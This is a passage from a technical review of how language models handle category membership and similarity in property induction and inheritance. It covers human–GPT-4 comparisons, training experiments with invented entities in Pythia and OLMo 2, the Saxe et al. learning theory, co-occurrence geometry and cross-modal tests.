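In Llama 3 and the larger Gemma, swaps at the second noun rarely worked in reverse, though the difference was less clear by the end of the question. The information at the second noun seems to include which concept is more general, and a similarity score could not supply that. This result comes from pairs that the model had answered correctly, and it is some of the better evidence that these models represent something like a membership link. But a swap might also fail in reverse simply because it was not trained for that question, whatever information it carries.

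The smaller Gemma's results depended heavily on the prompt. With slightly different wording and the model's usual chat format, it changed its answer for 55% of the reversed pairs instead of 24%, and swaps at the second noun worked in reverse only 22% to 27% of the time.

### Induction in people and GPT-4

Extending a property from robins to birds is property induction, for which similarity is a legitimate guide. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared how people and two OpenAI models do this. Most of their questions involve extending a property from members to a category, or from one member to another, so they do not test inheritance directly. But the results show which effects of similarity and membership a model shares with people.

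The first experiment used 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. In each pair, 110 people and the models chose the stronger argument. GPT-4 agreed with the people on several well-known effects. Both preferred to extend a property to similar things, and to generalise from typical members, such as robins, over atypical ones, such as penguins. Both also found a conclusion about birds stronger than one about animals when the evidence came from birds. GPT-3.5 did poorly and seemed to depend heavily on which argument came first. (GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before it answered, which the models in the experiments above did not do.)

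One of the comparisons does involve inheritance. Suppose that robins have some property. Is it more likely that all birds have it or that ostriches do? If all birds have it, so must ostriches, and therefore

P(ostriches have it) ≥ P(all birds have it)

Earlier studies had found that people often judge the conclusion about birds to be stronger, an error called the inclusion fallacy. It resembles the error with penguins, because people seem to let the oddness of ostriches outweigh the fact that they are birds. In this experiment, people clearly made the error only on the vehicle questions and showed no preference on the bird questions. GPT-4 clearly preferred the ostrich conclusion over the bird conclusion, as logic requires, and had no clear preference on the vehicle questions. On this one comparison, it respected membership at least as well as people did. The result also complicates judging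 models by how closely they resemble people, because people sometimes make mistakes by relying on similarity.

GPT-4 differed most from people when an extra piece of evidence should have weakened an argument. People tended to find "flies have this property, so bees have it" stronger than the same argument with orangutans added as further evidence. If orangutans also have the property, it is probably not specific to insects. GPT-4 strongly preferred the version with more evidence, and it often wrote that additional examples strengthen a conclusion.

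The similarity-coverage model, which the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990, explains the human preference by using both membership and similarity. In the version that Han and colleagues used, the strength of an argument about a specific conclusion is

strength = ½ × similarity of the conclusion to the closest premise + ½ × coverage

Coverage is the average similarity of all members of a category to their closest premise, and the category is the smallest one that includes everything in the argument. Suppose bees have a similarity of 0.6 to flies, and flies' coverage of insects is 0.7. The argument's strength is then 0.65. Adding orangutans as a premise makes "animal" the smallest category. Flies and orangutans together cover animals less well. If that coverage is 0.4, the strength falls to 0.5, even though bees are as similar to flies as before.

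In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 single arguments. On arguments about specific conclusions, GPT-4's ratings matched people's almost as well as those of the similarity-coverage model with human similarity ratings. They matched much less well when the conclusion was about a whole category. For arguments from one kind of mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's, although GPT-3.5's did. Han and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's additional training on human feedback made it less likely to go beyond established facts.

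That reluctance would be a fault in induction but might help with inheritance, where the model should extend a property only to members of the category. Good performance at one does not guarantee good performance at the other. GPT-4's knowledge of similarity was fairly good, as its ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6 in all three domains.

In the similarity-coverage model, category membership determines which comparisons matter, and similarity determines how strong the argument is. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest something comparable for people, with membership deciding whether something inherits a property and similarity affecting how confidently people say so. Their results for language models fit this only in part, since the models also answered "Yes" for some similar non-members. Testing the suggestion on people would require asking about bats, which resemble birds but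 aren't birds, as well as penguins, which are atypical birds.

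## How category-based generalisation arises in training

Tests of finished models on real animals can only partly separate the effects of category membership and similarity, because nobody knows which facts about those animals were in a model's training data. An experimenter who controls part of the training can choose which facts to include and which to withhold.

### Teaching a trained model that robins can dax

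An early version of this approach kept real animals and controlled only the new property. Misra and colleagues took the three masked models they had trained to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. They trained each one further on a sentence such as "a robin can dax" until it labelled the sentence true. Then they measured the probability it assigned to "true" when the same property was attributed to other animals, and reset the model before the next trial.

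Each model went through 2,400 trials, covering six categories of animal, eight invented properties and between one and five animals taught at a time. The researchers compared the remaining members of the category with two equally large groups of animals from outside it. One group contained the animals whose word vectors were closest to those of the taught animals, and the other was chosen at random. All three models extended the new property most strongly to members of the category.

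The models also extended a new property more strongly to animals that shared more known properties with the animals they had been taught have it. To separate this effect from that of category membership, Misra and colleagues picked out six animals that share more properties with another category than with their own (the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo). The models still favoured the animal's own category, extending a new property of dolphins more strongly to mammals than to fish.

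This is evidence against one simple kind of similarity, but it comes from six animals, each repeated with eight interchangeable properties to make 48 trials per model. The true-or-false training also included sentences such as "a dog is a canine", which teach membership directly. Misra and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the preference from their original training text, but say they cannot identify its source precisely.

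### Eight entities that no text mentions

*Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026) describes an experiment that replaces the animals as well. It uses eight invented entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and invented properties such as "chubbles bragely". The entities form four pairs of siblings, and the pairs form two groups of four entities. The members of each pair share two properties, as do the members of each group and of the whole set, so every entity has six.

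The training text only describes the properties of entities and never names these categories, so a model can discover the categories only from which entities share properties.

One entity, A, also has a "probe" property, which the text never attributes to A's sibling, B. The other six entities each have their own "control" property. The test is whether the model extends the probe property to B.

| Entity | Shared properties in common with B | Additional property in the training text |
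|---|---|---|
| A, the sibling of B | 6 | The probe |
| C and D, in the same group of four | 4 | One control each |
| E, F, G and H | 2 | One control each |

The researchers mixed these facts into the training of real language models. They resumed the original training of partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, in sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 steps, each batch contained 28 sequences of ordinary text and four about the entities, which made up roughly 2–4% of the tokens. Another 5,000 steps of ordinary text followed. The researchers trained the models only to predict the next token, not to judge properties.

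### The induction advantage

The measure of transfer compares how probable the probe and the controls are for B:

induction advantage = average over sentence templates of [log p(probe | B) − average over controls of log p(control | B)]

In a made-up example, a model gives the probe a log-probability of −4.0 for B. It gives −5.2 and −5.4 to the controls that belong to C and D, and −6.0, −6.1, −6.3 and −6.4 to the other four. The controls average −5.9, so the advantage in this template is 1.9, and the probe is about 6.7 times as probable as a typical control (e^1.9 ≈ 6.7). If the advantage in a second template is 1.1, the average advantage is 1.5.

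To make the phrases easy to compare, the researchers began the probe and the controls with the same verb, counted only the adverb after it, and used adverbs that all have the same number of tokens. Ten of the 12 test templates do not appear in training, so a model cannot succeed just by completing a familiar sentence.

In the example, the controls of C and D score higher than those of E to H, as expected if the model has also learned the groups of four. This difference is lost in the average, so the induction advantage measures only whether the model has grouped the siblings.

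### What the models learned

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe became more probable for B than the controls did. It remained less probable for B than for A, because the training text stated the probe only for A. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the probe's advantage over the controls for B disappeared. The text still contained the facts about the probe and controls, so the transfer must have depended on the shared properties.

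The siblings were an easy case, however, because they agree on all six shared properties and differ only in their names and the probe. Robins and sparrows differ in many more ways, so giving both siblings several properties of their own would make the test harder and more realistic.

The grouping also appeared in the models' internal activity. The researchers took each entity's representation from a middle or later layer and used a clustering method that joins the entities into pairs, then the pairs into fours. The method always produces a tree of the right shape, but eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways. It recovered the intended tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia 160M. It failed for both models when applied to versions that had not yet seen the entities.

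Each published tree comes from a single run, but across three runs with different invented words, the average similarity between two entities rose with the depth of the smallest category they shared. This is evidence that the models had learned the groups of four as well as the pairs.

### Experience, size and forgetting

With a few exceptions, models that had seen more ordinary text before the invented facts ended up with a larger induction advantage. Larger models had a smaller advantage. With the same invented facts, it shrank from the smallest Pythia model to the largest tested (2.8 billion parameters), and from the 1-billion to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

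The researchers suggest that large models can memorise each fact quickly, which reduces the need to represent what the entities share. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised the probe faster and showed a smaller advantage even in the first 1,000 steps. But the models kept the learning rates of their original training runs, so size may not have been the only difference between them. The researchers also note that they held the amount of data fixed, whereas in practice larger models get more data and might then generalise as well as the small ones.

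A smaller advantage is also not clearly a failure. The text attributes every property the siblings share to both of them, but across many batches it attributes the probe only to A. A learner that noticed this could reasonably conclude that B lacks the probe. People in induction experiments usually hear a new fact once, so they can infer very little from its absence elsewhere.

Both the memorised facts and the advantage decayed within a few hundred steps after the invented facts stopped appearing in training. In another experiment, the researchers kept the names but regrouped the entities with new properties. The models lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one.

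These results come from conditions that favour learning. The tree is small and balanced, it has no exceptions, and its facts appear in every batch. When the researchers tried sparser exposure, the models failed to memorise even the stated facts. But with Pythia's original, much larger batches, where the invented text fell to around 0.1% of the tokens, the probe still became more probable for B than the controls, though more slowly.

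### When the new property is only in the prompt

In a further experiment, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B learned only the shared properties in training. The prompt then stated which entity had the probe and which had the controls. After the prompt repeated this list a few times, the models extended the probe to the sibling. They had evidently stored the grouping in a form they could apply to a property absent from training.

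The researchers then gave the models prompts that grouped the entities differently from the training text. As the prompt repeated its facts, the models came to extend the probe to the entity closest in the prompt instead of the one closest in training. A grouping learned over thousands of steps therefore does not fully determine how a model generalises. This fits the results on edited facts, where models usually made better use of facts in the text than of changes to their weights.

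### Siblings instead of categories

All of this is property induction rather than property inheritance, because the tests check whether a property generalises from one member of a category to another, and no sentence states a fact about a category. Since the categories have no names, the model has no membership link to follow. A and B may simply have similar representations, so that what the model learns about one affects its answers about the other.

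The researchers argue that their design would extend to category names, because "is an animal" is formally just another property that several entities share. That is true of how a model might learn the name, but inheritance also requires it to use the name as a subject. Suppose the text described both siblings as "florps" and then included the sentence "florps chubble bragely", without applying the new property to either sibling by name. To extend the property to B, the model would have to connect this sentence, which begins with "florps", to sentences about B in which the word had appeared only at the end. A direct test of inheritance could use this setup and add a similar entity explicitly described as not a florp.

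### Why shared properties bring representations together

The experiment draws on a theory of how such groups can form without anyone naming them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse a simple network that learns to list the properties of an item. The item activates a hidden layer through one set of connections, and the hidden layer activates the properties through another. No unit represents a category, but items with similar properties come to produce similar patterns of activity in the hidden layer, as in Rogers and McClelland's network.

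The theory breaks the table of items and properties into separate contrasts. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one contrast sets the animals against the plants, another the canary against the salmon, and another the oak against the rose. Each has a strength *s* (its singular value), which is greater when the contrast accounts for more of the table. The time the network takes to learn a contrast is approximately

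t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the tiny strength the contrast has at the start. Strong contrasts therefore come first, and these are usually the broad ones.

The calculation is easy with the eight invented entities. For each contrast, we add up the properties that an entity shares with each entity on its own side, including itself. We then subtract those it shares with each entity on the other side and take the square root of the result.

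| Contrast | In common with own side | In common with other side | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups of four | 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | √12 ≈ 3.5 |
| The two pairs within a group | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | √4 = 2 |
| The two siblings in a pair | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A network of this kind would learn the broadest contrast in roughly 60% of the time it needed to learn the next one. Only the probe, and not the shared properties, would cause it to separate the siblings.

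Saxe and colleagues also derive how far a new property spreads. If the network learns that item *i* has it, the strength of the property for item *j* is

(h_i · h_j) / |h_i|²

where h_i and h_j are the hidden patterns of the two items. Suppose the network has so far learned only to distinguish plants from animals, and both a pine and a rose have the one-number pattern (2). A new property of pines then spreads to roses at full strength, since 4/4 = 1. Later, the network also distinguishes trees from flowers, and the patterns become (2, 1) for the pine and (2, −1) for the rose. The strength falls to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Children's inductions narrow in a similar way as they grow older.

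Because the network learns broad contrasts first, it also makes errors that are not in its training data. Partway through training, it starts to predict that salmon can fly, because it has learned to distinguish animals from plants but not yet birds from fish.

In this theory, a network that seems to generalise by category is generalising by similarity. Members of a category are similar because they share properties. The clustering results fit this theory, so they are not evidence that Pythia or OLMo 2 contains a membership link. However, Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot handle computations that depend on context, or bind items to roles. A model needs to do both to work out which of two invented animals in a prompt is the robin.

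### A hierarchy from words that appear together

Ordinary text is not a neat list of properties, but it may produce the same structure in another way. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur near each other in text. They measure this for two words *i* and *j* with

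M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were unrelated. On average, M is about 1.967 × e^(−1.235d) for words *d* steps apart. The table converts this into how often they occur together compared with chance.

| Example | Steps apart | M | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
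| Bird and animal | 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| Bird and fish | 2 | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| Bird and flower | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

(These are values of the fitted curve, and particular pairs of words can differ a good deal from it.)

Nava and Wyart prove that if M falls with distance in this way in a regular tree, the main directions in which word vectors vary will separate broad branches first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. In both cases, the vectors matched the theory much better than they did when the words were shuffled.

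Nava and Wyart's result weakens another argument for a special mechanism. In language models, the difference between the vectors for a category and one of its members is roughly at right angles to the category's own vector. Earlier researchers argued that this structure arises because it is useful, since it would let a model change which animal it is describing while still describing an animal. Nava and Wyart obtain nearly the same pattern from co-occurrence alone, so the structure's existence does not show that models use it, although they could.

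The proof covers word vectors of the word2vec type, and no such theory exists yet for training a full language model. The tests also left out ambiguous words. This mechanism also cannot easily explain how the invented entities came to be grouped. Each training sequence about the shared properties listed all the relevant entities in random order, so siblings should not have appeared near each other more often than other pairs. Their grouping must have come from the properties.

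### From text to images

If a model has learned from text that crows are birds, it might apply this link to other kinds of input, such as pictures. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* tests this by connecting a language model to an image system trained without text. The researchers trained only the connection between the two, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" They withheld some or all of the questions about 53 broader categories, such as birds and tools.

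The combined system could often tell whether a new image contained a bird, even without training questions about the broader categories. When the language model had random weights, accuracy was close to chance. The link from crow to bird must therefore have come from the language model's training text.

The researchers then changed which pictures went with which words. In one version, "crow" went with pictures of another bird, such as penguins. In the other, "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks, and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. A system that only followed the link from "crow" to "bird" should do equally well in both. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest language model they used. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

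| Training pictures | Score on the withheld categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Swapped within a category | 79.8 |
| Swapped across categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

A score of 50 is about chance level, so the system seems to have learned nothing useful about the broader categories from kayaks labelled as crows. It did better on categories whose pictures resemble one another, but the language model's knowledge of the links had no detectable effect on which categories the system recognised. The researchers conclude that the system needs the members of a category to look alike and does not apply the links as an arbitrary rule.

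It is less certain that looking alike is enough. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped the pictures of whole categories, for example pairing the names of birds with pictures of school supplies, so the members of each category still looked alike. The system scored 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the correct pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers count 51.5 as a success because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But 51.5 is hardly better than a coin toss, and the score with the correct pictures was not much higher, so the experiment was probably too small to settle the question.
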